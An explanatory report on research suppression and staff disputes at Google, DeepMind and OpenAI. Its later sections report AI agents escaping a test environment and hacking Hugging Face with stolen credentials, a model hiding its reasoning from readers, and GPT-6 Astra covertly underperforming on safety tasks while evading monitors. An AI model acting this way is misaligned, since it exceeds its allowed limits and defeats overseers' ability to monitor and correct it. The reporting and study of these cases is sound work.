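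The paper was rather tame, which is an argument against this explanation, but managers can overreact to a mild paper. It mentioned BERT more than a dozen times, but it also criticised OpenAI's models, and other researchers had already published most of the evidence. An academic who saw it after submission called it "middle of the road". Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* found the published version so "bland and uncontroversial" that it was hard to see how approving it could have hurt Google in any meaningful way. This shows only that suppressing the paper was a poor way to protect Google's image. Mitchell had told executives at the time that publishing it would help show the company could police itself.

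Some people at Google suspected a turf war, in which other responsible AI teams, with closer ties to product groups, thought Gebru's team was encroaching on their work. Nobody has publicly established who first wanted the paper stopped. It is also unclear whether the new rules played any part, because Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. The review's list of subjects didn't include language models, although "bias in Google's services" could have covered BERT. The June policy and the November order are good evidence that Google was becoming more cautious, but not that the policy led to the order.

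Google may have been trying to protect its reputation, but the dispute damaged it. The conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, a researcher at the University of Western Ontario, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Nearly 2,700 employees signed a letter supporting Gebru. Dean admitted in May 2021 that the company had taken a "reputational hit" among people interested in AI ethics.

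### The personnel dispute

Gebru sent her message to the mailing list twelve days after the withdrawal order, so it can't have been the reason for the order. It does help explain why Google wanted her to leave at once. As a manager, she had told hundreds of colleagues to stop working on the company's diversity programmes, which gave Google a reason to object that was unrelated to language models.

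Gebru had also been in conflict with management for two years. She and Mitchell had complained to Dean about the treatment of women, and in 2019 they helped circulate a document which stated that managers dismissed observations about inequality as "temper tantrums". One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm" and that some people avoided certain technical topics for fear of arguing about race or gender. Gebru didn't deny that one such dispute became heated, but said it had forced people to pay attention. According to Google, managers told her so little about the objections to the paper partly because they feared she would spread them around the company.

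Gebru, one of very few Black women in Google's research division, blamed racism and sexism as well as censorship. She argued that managers would not have treated other researchers this way. The secrecy of the feedback and the refusal to discuss revisions fit her account, but a company that expected a public fight might have acted the same way. Dean had given her a glowing annual review in October, so he probably wasn't looking for a reason to remove her then, but the review is little evidence of the other managers' motives.

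The remaining team members sided with Gebru. Fortune (2020) reported that their list of demands asked the company to remove Kacholia from their chain of management because they had "lost trust in her as a leader". They also wanted Gebru to return.

Mitchell believed discrimination had contributed to Gebru's departure. According to people inside Google, she wrote a program to collect notes from her work email about incidents she considered discriminatory. On 20 January 2021 Google said that it had suspended her and that she had set off an internal security system. It fired her on 19 February, citing "multiple violations of our code of conduct" and of its security policies, including the removal of confidential business documents. Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing.

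Both accounts can be true. Mitchell may have had a good motive for copying the files and still have broken a rule that most employers would enforce. Outsiders can't judge how sensitive the documents were. It is natural to suspect retaliation, because she had helped write the disputed paper and was one of four Google researchers who had told Reuters in December that the company was starting to interfere with studies of potential harms. But Google said it fired her over the files, and no public evidence shows that it would have fired her without them. Her case is therefore weaker evidence about the freedom to publish than Gebru's, which began with a paper. Bengio, who had managed both women, later left for Apple.

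### Google's changes to its review in 2021

Google's research executives promised changes at the staff meeting where Dean criticised the emissions figures, which took place the day the company fired Mitchell. Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani told staff they had to accept the discomfort of self-critical research. Maggie Johnson, the division's chief operating officer, said that teams were already testing a questionnaire that assessed a project's risk and guided its authors through review. The company would introduce it more widely by the end of June, and most papers would need no extra vetting, according to the recording that Reuters heard.

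Dean also apologised in a memo for how Google had handled Gebru's departure, though not for the order to withdraw the paper. He wrote that the company "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", according to CNN Business' *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits after controversy*. Google put Marian Croak, an engineering executive who had earlier asked Gebru for a copy of the paper, in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI and related subjects.

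Clearer rules would help authors, especially if they learned of objections before a conference deadline, but wouldn't necessarily make the company more willing to publish criticism. Dean had also promised firmer guidance on Google's "research goals and priorities". A Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers, product teams and other specialists. This suggests that ordinary papers would get through review more easily, but a paper like Gebru's would face more reviewers than before.

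It is unclear whether Google introduced the questionnaire on schedule or how it affected decisions. The reforms the executives described also left out the names of the people who reviewed Gebru's paper and an account of how they had reached their decision, both of which she had asked for. Without this information, an author can't tell whether an objection comes from an expert in the subject or from someone whose product the paper criticises. Reports of stricter publication rules at Google DeepMind followed in 2025.

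A similar dispute later arose over a rebuttal of Google's well-known *Nature* study on using AI to design computer chips. Satrajit Chatterjee, a Google researcher, led the team that wrote the rebuttal. Google refused to let them publish it and soon afterwards dismissed Chatterjee, according to four anonymous employees cited in Techlife's *Google AI With High-end Atmosphere, Academic Dark "Vanity Fair"*. Ghahramani, by then a vice president, replied that Google had examined the rebuttal's claims and found that the paper did not meet the company's standards for publication.

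That may be true, since a company shouldn't have to publish a bad rebuttal just because it is critical. But Dean co-wrote the *Nature* study, so his own division was deciding whether to publish a rebuttal of his work. A journal would try to find reviewers with no such connection.

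## Reports of withheld research at Google DeepMind and OpenAI in 2025

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. In December, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Both reports relied mostly on anonymous sources.

### DeepMind's embargo

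DeepMind, the London lab Google bought in 2014, became famous for publishing breakthroughs such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). They said the company wanted to protect its edge in AI. Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals and that some papers had to wait six months. Nolan specifies in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026) that the embargo applied to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI.

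Three former scientists said DeepMind was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or that showed weaknesses in Google's Gemini model compared with rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4. The lab had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider field. In its reported response, it did not deny the embargo or the extra approvals, so there is little reason to doubt that they existed. It also did not say whether a paper could be refused because it showed a poor result for Gemini.

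Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI-for-science startup Iris.ai, called the new rules the end of an era of openness. She found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily again. She may be right about the general mood, but the reported embargo applied to strategic generative AI work, and protein science is further from Google's main business.

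### Commercial secrecy and reputation

The extra review that Google added in 2020 dealt largely with subjects that could embarrass the company or get it into legal trouble. The scientists who spoke to the Financial Times described a second motive, commercial secrecy, which means keeping useful information, such as training methods, from rivals.

Secrecy keeps both successes and failures out of print, and may make a company look less capable than it is. A company protecting its reputation mostly withholds failures, so its products look better or safer than they are.

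A delayed paper often fits both motives. Suppose researchers at DeepMind discover that Gemini misreads long contracts, trace the fault to one step in its training, and fix it. Their paper would show OpenAI how to fix the same fault, but it would also reveal to Google's customers that Gemini had been misreading their contracts. A manager could delay the paper for either reason and mention only the first, which sounds more respectable. Six months later, Google may have replaced the model, so rivals would gain less from the paper and customers would care less about it.

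If a test shows that Gemini scores below GPT-4 but reveals nothing about how Google built it, withholding the result mainly protects Google's reputation, because rivals could learn much the same by running both models themselves. Withholding a paper on the faults of OpenAI's models looks more like secrecy, because the paper should make Google look better by comparison but could help OpenAI fix its product. Google may also have feared that OpenAI would respond by publishing the faults of Google's models. The scientists said DeepMind held back both types of paper, which suggests that it had both motives or had become cautious about everything.

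### Whether the rules cost DeepMind staff

According to Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information, DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023. By the third quarter of 2026 it was hiring about two, Nolan reported. Its share of such hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, which his researchers think may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

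This is weak evidence about the rules. Both comparisons start about two years before the Financial Times report, and without figures for the months around April 2025, nobody can tell whether the decline sped up when the rules took effect. The ratio can also fall because a company hires fewer people, even if departures don't increase. OpenAI and Anthropic were growing very fast over the same years and would have taken a larger share of hires regardless of DeepMind's publication rules.

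Nolan also asked five current and former DeepMind staff to explain the departures. They cited cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's place in the AI race, low morale, and stock in companies that had not yet gone public. They did not mention publication rules. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) had reported other grievances, including three missed release deadlines for Gemini 3.5 Pro and a public dispute between the company and its staff over defence contracts.

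The leavers' destinations also suggest that the rules were not a main cause of their leaving, since somebody who mainly wanted to publish freely would more likely have gone to a university. In the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI. Meta had added a review for its research lab in 2025, and Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes how AI companies in general now keep private some research they might once have shared.

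The rules may still have mattered to people who joined before 2023, for whom a six-month embargo was probably one more sign that the job had changed. One former engineer told Nolan that these people thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google".

### OpenAI's economists

Landymore reports in *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* that four sources told WIRED at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had quit in frustration over what they could publish. One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. In a parting message to colleagues, he described a tension between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025).

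Landymore's article made Cunningham's claim sound stronger than it does in the words eWeek quotes. Landymore paraphrased Cunningham's phrase as "propaganda arm", under a headline that described Cunningham as accusing OpenAI of hiding the truth. In the quoted words, Cunningham describes pressure on a team to do two jobs at once. This is a serious complaint, but it isn't an allegation that anyone falsified or blocked a study.

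An outside economist who had worked with OpenAI, also speaking anonymously, told WIRED that the company increasingly published work that glorified its technology. A September OpenAI study of how people use ChatGPT presented the chatbot as a source of economic value, and a later one found that AI saved workers 40 to 60 minutes a day. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, thought the ChatGPT study could be useful to elected officials, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025).

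Cunningham, who now works for the evaluator METR, had co-written research on how people use ChatGPT, according to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*. So the complaint doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's published findings were wrong, because a team can publish accurate good news while leaving out accurate bad news.

The team's place in the company gives some reason to worry about this. Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a former political operative known for damage control, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. Until October 2024, the economists belonged to a research team that advised on how to prepare for very capable AI. Lehane has to defend OpenAI to politicians, and a bleak study of jobs would make that harder, though the move doesn't prove that he changed any findings.

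OpenAI denied suppressing research. Spokesperson Rob Friedlander told WIRED that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. The expansion doesn't settle the dispute, because a larger team can still avoid certain conclusions.

After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff in a Slack message seen by WIRED that he didn't want the company to avoid "hard subjects". He argued that people expect OpenAI to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. According to Landymore, Kwon wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish.

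Kwon has a point, since a company that predicted mass unemployment and did nothing about it would look irresponsible. But if staff took his message to mean that every worrying finding needs a remedy before publication, they would face a condition that few universities impose. A remedy for job losses may take far longer to develop than an estimate of them, and may not exist, so a paper could be delayed for a long time without anyone formally refusing it. The message is consistent with what WIRED's sources described, but it doesn't confirm that OpenAI held back any particular study.

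Commercial secrecy is a weaker explanation in OpenAI's case than in DeepMind's, because an estimate of how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs doesn't help a rival build a better model. The underlying records could show competitors who uses ChatGPT and for what, but OpenAI could protect them by publishing only totals. If OpenAI did withhold such estimates, it was more likely protecting its reputation or its position with governments.

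### Brundage and Toner

An earlier complaint about publishing at OpenAI came from Miles Brundage, who had led the company's policy research and then the team that included the economists. He left in October 2024 after six years. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that reviewers now looked at OpenAI's output from so many angles that he struggled to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He called some limits on publishing in industry reasonable and mentioned that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies, but said that for him the limits had "become too much". His other reasons for leaving included a lack of time for research and a wish to be less biased.

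Brundage complained about topics, not altered findings, so his case is better evidence that review discourages certain subjects than that it distorts results. He thanked Kwon and Sam Altman, the chief executive, for comments on drafts of the post. Their comments may explain its mild tone, or he may have been on good terms with them.

Altman's 2023 objection to a paper by Helen Toner was more plainly about reputation. Toner sat on OpenAI's board and had co-written a paper on AI safety that implicitly criticised the company. Meyer (2024) recounts in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that Altman "laid into" her over it. This became known after the board briefly removed Altman that November. Toner was a director, not a staff researcher, and the paper came out, so OpenAI didn't withhold anything. But an employee who heard how the chief executive had treated a board member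 might well hesitate to submit something similar.

### The 2026 study of jobs

OpenAI has since published a study with some unwelcome findings. In *The AI jobs transition framework*, Richmond (2026), an economist at OpenAI, sorted 921 American occupations by how AI might affect them. Richmond started with an earlier estimate of how many of each occupation's tasks AI could help with, then judged whether the job needs a human because of the law, a personal relationship or physical work. Richmond also estimated how much more of the service people would buy if it became cheaper.

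An occupation is at high risk of automation if AI can do much of the work, the job doesn't require a human, and lower prices would not bring in enough new customers. If the job does require a human but demand would not grow enough, Richmond expects the work to "reorganize", possibly with fewer people. If demand would grow enough, the occupation may expand.

| Group | Share of jobs | Task time AI could affect | Task time reflected in ChatGPT use | Unemployment, early 2024 | Unemployment, early 2026 |
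|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | 90.0% | 23.8% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Will reorganize | 24% | 67.1% | 14.9% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| May grow | 12% | 72.4% | 22.7% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Less immediate change | 46% | 27.4% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 5.1% |

The first two groups make up 42 percent of the jobs, or about 62 million. It is awkward for an AI company to report that so many people work in occupations at risk of automation or shrinking employment. Richmond stresses that the groups are not forecasts of job losses, and the study does not estimate how many people AI has put or will put out of work.

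The method is too rough for such an estimate. Richmond used OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 to classify occupations by whether they need humans and to estimate how demand would respond to lower prices, and calls those demand figures "GPT-generated proxies". A different model or prompt might put many jobs in different groups.

The unemployment rate rose most in the jobs that AI affects least, which is reassuring. But Richmond grouped unemployed people by their most recent occupation, so the comparison presumably leaves out graduates who have never had a job. It also doesn't separate young workers from older ones.

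Outside researchers did find a problem among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of Americans and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The economists agree with OpenAI that there is no sign of widespread job losses, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) cautions that their data can't establish how much of the gap AI caused. Still, it would be useful for OpenAI's economists to test this result against their own records.

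OpenAI presented Richmond's study more optimistically than its numbers justify. The report lists 24 percent of jobs as ones that "may see declining employment". *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), a summary that OpenAI filed under "Global Affairs", describes the same jobs as "likely to reorganize". The report also uses that label, and the summary acknowledges further down that some activities may need less labour and that the first effects may appear in entry-level hiring.

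The summary may owe as much to carelessness as to spin, since one of its changes makes AI look worse for software developers. It gives them as an example of a job that will reorganize, whereas Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026), which reported the study first, gave them as an example of a job that could grow. Press coverage was also positive. Morningstar wrote that "just 18%" of jobs were at higher risk and left the declining 24 percent out of its opening paragraphs, though Axios included that figure.

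OpenAI's economists can evidently publish some unfavourable findings. The accounts given to WIRED could still be accurate, because they described 2025, and after the complaints became public the company had a good reason to show it could discuss job losses. Richmond also ends with policy advice for each group of jobs, which fits Kwon's preference for problems that come with solutions.

### Outside economists and OpenAI's review

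In June 2026 OpenAI opened its Economic Research Exchange, which it describes as a way to produce "credible, independent evidence" on AI's effects on the economy (OpenAI, 2026). In the request for proposals, it offers each project $25,000, another $7,500 a month for a research assistant, and access to product and usage data under a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). The suggested questions include whether AI is displacing workers and who isn't benefiting from it.

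The economists design and analyse their studies independently, but they have to share intermediate findings with OpenAI's team and put any publication through an agreed company review for accuracy, privacy, legal issues and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary grounds for review, but "context" could mean anything from an extra sentence about the data to pressure to soften a conclusion. The request sets no time limit for the review and doesn't specify who decides if an economist and the company disagree. OpenAI calls these terms preliminary, and the signed contracts may be clearer.

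Other arrangements come with fewer conditions. When Brundage left, OpenAI offered his new venture money, computing credits and early access to models, and assured him there would be no pre-publication review. Google gives each economist in a similar programme $100,000 in unrestricted funding, according to Google's *AI and economy researchers*. Neither offer mentions access to records of user activity. Such access gives OpenAI a better reason to check the Exchange's papers.

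OpenAI has named the programme's first 19 researchers, who are working on 14 projects. They work at universities and research institutes, so in a dispute with OpenAI they could lose access to data but would keep their salaries. Publishing the names also makes it harder for a study to disappear, because anyone can ask a listed economist what happened to it. It is too early to judge the programme by its results, since the company planned to choose the projects by the end of July 2026 and even the short ones take two to six months.

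### Telling suppression from ordinary selection

Research groups start more studies than they publish, because the data turn out to be thin, a result doesn't hold up, or a manager would rather fund something else. OpenAI could therefore publish few bleak findings without suppressing any. AI may also have done little measurable damage to overall employment so far, in which case honest economists would write mostly reassuring papers.

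The best way to tell suppression from ordinary selection would be a log that listed every study before its results were known and recorded each decision to release, delay or drop the work, with the date and the reason. If reviewers approved good news more often or more quickly than bad news in drafts of similar quality, ordinary selection would be a poor explanation. At DeepMind, outsiders could learn a lot from which papers appeared after the six-month delay. If papers on new methods came out on time and papers on Gemini's weaknesses didn't, Google would be protecting its reputation as well as its secrets.

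Single cases can also be persuasive. Reuters showed how Google's reviewers had affected papers in 2020 by comparing drafts with published versions. It would be similarly persuasive if an economist left OpenAI, used outside data to repeat a study the company had refused, and got it through peer review. eWeek, Gizmodo and Landymore all relay WIRED's report but don't identify any study that OpenAI blocked.

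Without such records, the accounts depend on what the sources could have known. Any DeepMind scientist who tried to publish would have come across the embargo and the approvals. Seven people described the tougher process and the company didn't deny it, so that part of the account is well supported. The claim about Gemini's weaknesses is less certain because it comes from three former employees, and managers may not have told them the real reason for a delay.

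WIRED had fewer sources for its main claim, but it had seen Kwon's message, and Cunningham is a named researcher who knew the work directly. Readers can therefore safely conclude that Cunningham felt pressure towards advocacy, and that Kwon answered the concern by stressing the company's responsibility to act. The claim that OpenAI held back unfavourable findings depends on people whose jobs and grievances readers can't check, and who may have been repeating one another.

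## OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers in 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026. The company says they mishandled sensitive information and denies retaliating against them. The researchers say they followed the company's norms as these stood at the time. They complained under their own names after losing their jobs, unlike most of the people who complained about OpenAI's economic research in 2025, who were anonymous. The dispute is over what staff may share with outside experts, which affects who can check a company's safety research before it is published.

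### A hack and a suspected leak

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter of 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe their careers and defend their conduct. Korbak had worked at Anthropic and co-wrote OpenAI's safety strategy. Wang had led a team at the UK government's AI institute, AISI, and helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, where he studied misaligned AI. Before joining OpenAI, the three had started a paper with people from across the industry on "chain-of-thought monitorability", which is how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers.

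In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni was also involved in the investigation.

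On 1 September, The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI suspected that someone had leaked the details. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, says that security staff called the three researchers into meetings that month and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of describing its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

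OpenAI reportedly found that the researchers' chats with Greenblatt were set to delete messages automatically after a chosen time. An employer can reasonably object to that setting in conversations about its secrets, since it can't check afterwards what its staff wrote. But many people use the setting for ordinary privacy, and missing messages can't be used to prove either that the researchers leaked secrets or that they didn't.

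### The researchers' accounts

Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he communicated with METR. In his description of the meeting, which Forlini (2026) quotes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.

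According to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation also had no precedent, and OpenAI was developing its internal policies while the work went on. The letter's claim that Korbak "made every effort" to stay within those policies is slightly weaker than a claim that he never broke one. It is plausible that the rules were unsettled, because few companies had ever had to explain to outsiders how their agents hacked another firm.

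Wang said OpenAI's stated reason for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared alongside her own, with nothing to show which inbox they belonged to. She said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

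OpenAI should be able to confirm or refute most of Wang's account. If she is right, the company has dated records of two requests to IT and a message sent promptly to the executive. It could say whether these records exist without revealing anything about the email she opened.

Balesni was working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and shared materials only after removing sensitive details. OpenAI may disagree with him about what was sensitive, and telling a manager about a project is different from getting approval for each document. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for "prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation", ABC News reported.

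All three deny that they were The Information's source. They argue that they had no reason to leak the story because it undermined their attempt to get AI companies to agree on limits for designs that are hard to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a board-level memo that someone had shared, and say OpenAI never raised it with them.

### What OpenAI has not disclosed

OpenAI first said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October, the day after the letter, it wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It also denied that it had fired them over safety concerns or for speaking out. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, and did not link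 the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard. OpenAI may have objected to the channel he used or to a particular detail he shared, rather than to his talking to METR at all, but it has not publicly said so. It has also not disclosed which policies the researchers broke, what information they shared and with whom, or whether all three did the same thing. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) contains two clues. Bloomberg had reported that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI had told the Wall Street Journal that the violations involved "accessing" as well as handling information. The second clue would fit Wang's account of the email.

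Employers have decent reasons to keep quiet about a dismissal, such as the former employee's privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. Privacy matters less here because the researchers have published their own accounts. OpenAI could at least name the policies, which would reveal no technical secrets and would help the remaining staff know what to avoid.

The main question is whether a clear rule existed when the researchers shared the information. OpenAI may have had a general ban on disclosing model designs but no settled rules for working with METR on an urgent investigation. In that case, both sides' accounts would be accurate. Staff also had some warning that sharing could get them fired. In April 2024, OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, although he said he had only given three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document. His firing weakens the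 letter's suggestion that the company punished conduct it had considered normal a month earlier. It also means OpenAI had more than two years to write down what was allowed.

OpenAI had other reasons to be nervous. Weeks before the dismissals, police had arrested one of its engineers, who was accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Contact with outsiders probably played a part in at least Korbak's and Balesni's dismissals, based on their accounts and the Wall Street Journal's findings. But nobody has shown publicly that either of them gave away a secret.

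Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October to ask what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They gave the company until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions.

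### Checking a finding before it is published

Safety researchers often show drafts and early results to people outside their company. Suppose an employee at an AI lab finds that a new model hides its reasoning when there are signs that someone will read it. An outside evaluator could look at the prompts and a sample of answers, suggest a more ordinary explanation, and try the same test on another company's model. These checks could show the author that the finding is wrong before publication.

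This sort of exchange also makes it harder to suppress a result. The company can block a paper without leaving a public trace if nobody outside has seen it, but once METR has seen a draft, people outside the company know the study exists and can ask what happened to it.

Unclear rules discourage both uses. A cautious employee will ask permission for every conversation, send a summary instead of the data, or not bother. The letter says former colleagues are now afraid to speak and work as they used to. Its writers had already left and were defending themselves, so their account of the mood inside the company is weaker evidence, and they don't say how many people feel this way. But even staff who trust OpenAI's version of events could plausibly be afraid, because the company's statements don't explain what is and isn't allowed.

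OpenAI has reason to limit what staff share, because the design of a leading model is worth a great deal to rivals and safety groups talk to several companies at once. A workable rule would list which kinds of information staff may share, with which organisations and through which channels, and name someone who must answer requests quickly. Korbak and colleagues similarly urge OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

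They also want OpenAI to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research in for six days, and critics thought it gave METR too little time and access. Anthropic also promised in September to let outside evaluators verify its safety practices. With longer visits, less would depend on private messages. But the evaluators would still need employees to tell them which records matter, and an employee who has just watched three colleagues leave may be reluctant to tell them.

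### Whistleblower law and publishing

The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but the law probably doesn't protect what OpenAI accuses them of doing. Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, as saying that existing law protects whistleblowers in California when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not when they go to private third parties or the press. Bullock knew of no law that covers disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He took no position on whether OpenAI was right to fire the three.

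California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives special protections to employees of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but only to those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage. The company may not punish employees for such a report or use a contract to prevent it.

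Publishing a paper is not among the disclosures SB 53 protects. If a safety researcher discovered that her company had ignored a catastrophic risk, the law would forbid the company to punish her for sending a draft paper about it to the attorney general, but would not stop the company from firing her for posting the same draft online without permission.

Most of the research that companies have contested wouldn't qualify even as a report to the attorney general. A paper on biased language models or a survey of frustrated ethics staff rarely describes a specific danger of mass death, and many of the researchers don't work on critical safety incidents. California's older whistleblower law covers employees in general but protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a company can legally treat its users unfairly or rush its tests. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator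 Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would protect a broader range of AI workers and let them report concerns to Congress, but as introduced it would not give them a right to publish either.

SB 53 protects complaints made inside the company, which matters for the three researchers. Balesni says he discussed his work with board members and executives. If he warned them of a danger the law covers and OpenAI fired him for the warning, he might have a case. If it fired him for sending documents to outsiders, he probably wouldn't. OpenAI's motive could therefore decide whether the law protects him, and the two sides disagree about what that motive was.

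### The writer of the launch reports resigns

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, also left after three and a half years at the company. He explained why in an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, two days after news of the dismissals broke. According to a summary in The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote that AI firms were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's sprint from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

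Robinson objects to the habit of fixing problems as they come up. He thinks this will fail once AI agents can act on their own, and gives the Hugging Face attack as an example of a pattern across the industry. He asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, run nonstop and lock up hospital systems. He wants AI labs to work more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, where backup systems stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. He thinks new laws alone won't be enough because the problem is cultural.

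A launch safety report is poorly suited to an argument like this. It can state that a model passed a test for hacking ability, but it would not normally mention that the testers wanted another month or that the launch date was fixed before they started. It also comes out with the product, so a report that concluded the company was moving too fast would contradict the decision to release it, and Robinson could write that only as a private citizen.

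His reported complaint is about speed and carelessness, so his essay gives readers a reason to ask what a report leaves out about how the tests were done. It doesn't mean the 12 reports were false, because a hurried company can still describe its test results accurately.

In one example, the House Democrats' letter cites a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep launches on schedule. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention those warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August. If the newspaper's account is right, this was a disagreement about how OpenAI tests its models, which a list of test results wouldn't reveal.

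OpenAI replied to Robinson that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. There is some support for this in its recent decisions to cancel a model after finding safety problems in testing and to stop training its most advanced models, which puts a company at a disadvantage against its competitors. But OpenAI took these steps after a public scandal, and Robinson argues that a company should be careful before something goes wrong.

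### A bad result that OpenAI published

In November 2026, a month after the dismissals, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, reporting that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research than on comparable tasks, without disclosing this to the people who had requested the work. The company's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance, and its researchers did not find the exact cause.

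The findings are awkward for OpenAI because the model is one of its main products and AI companies increasingly use such models for safety research. The monitors' failure also suggests that staff could have relied on bad work without noticing. OpenAI released the report anyway, so it does not suppress every unwelcome safety result. The report also covers hidden misbehaviour and weak monitoring, which are close to what Korbak and Balesni had worked on, so their departure evidently did not stop OpenAI from publishing on the subject.

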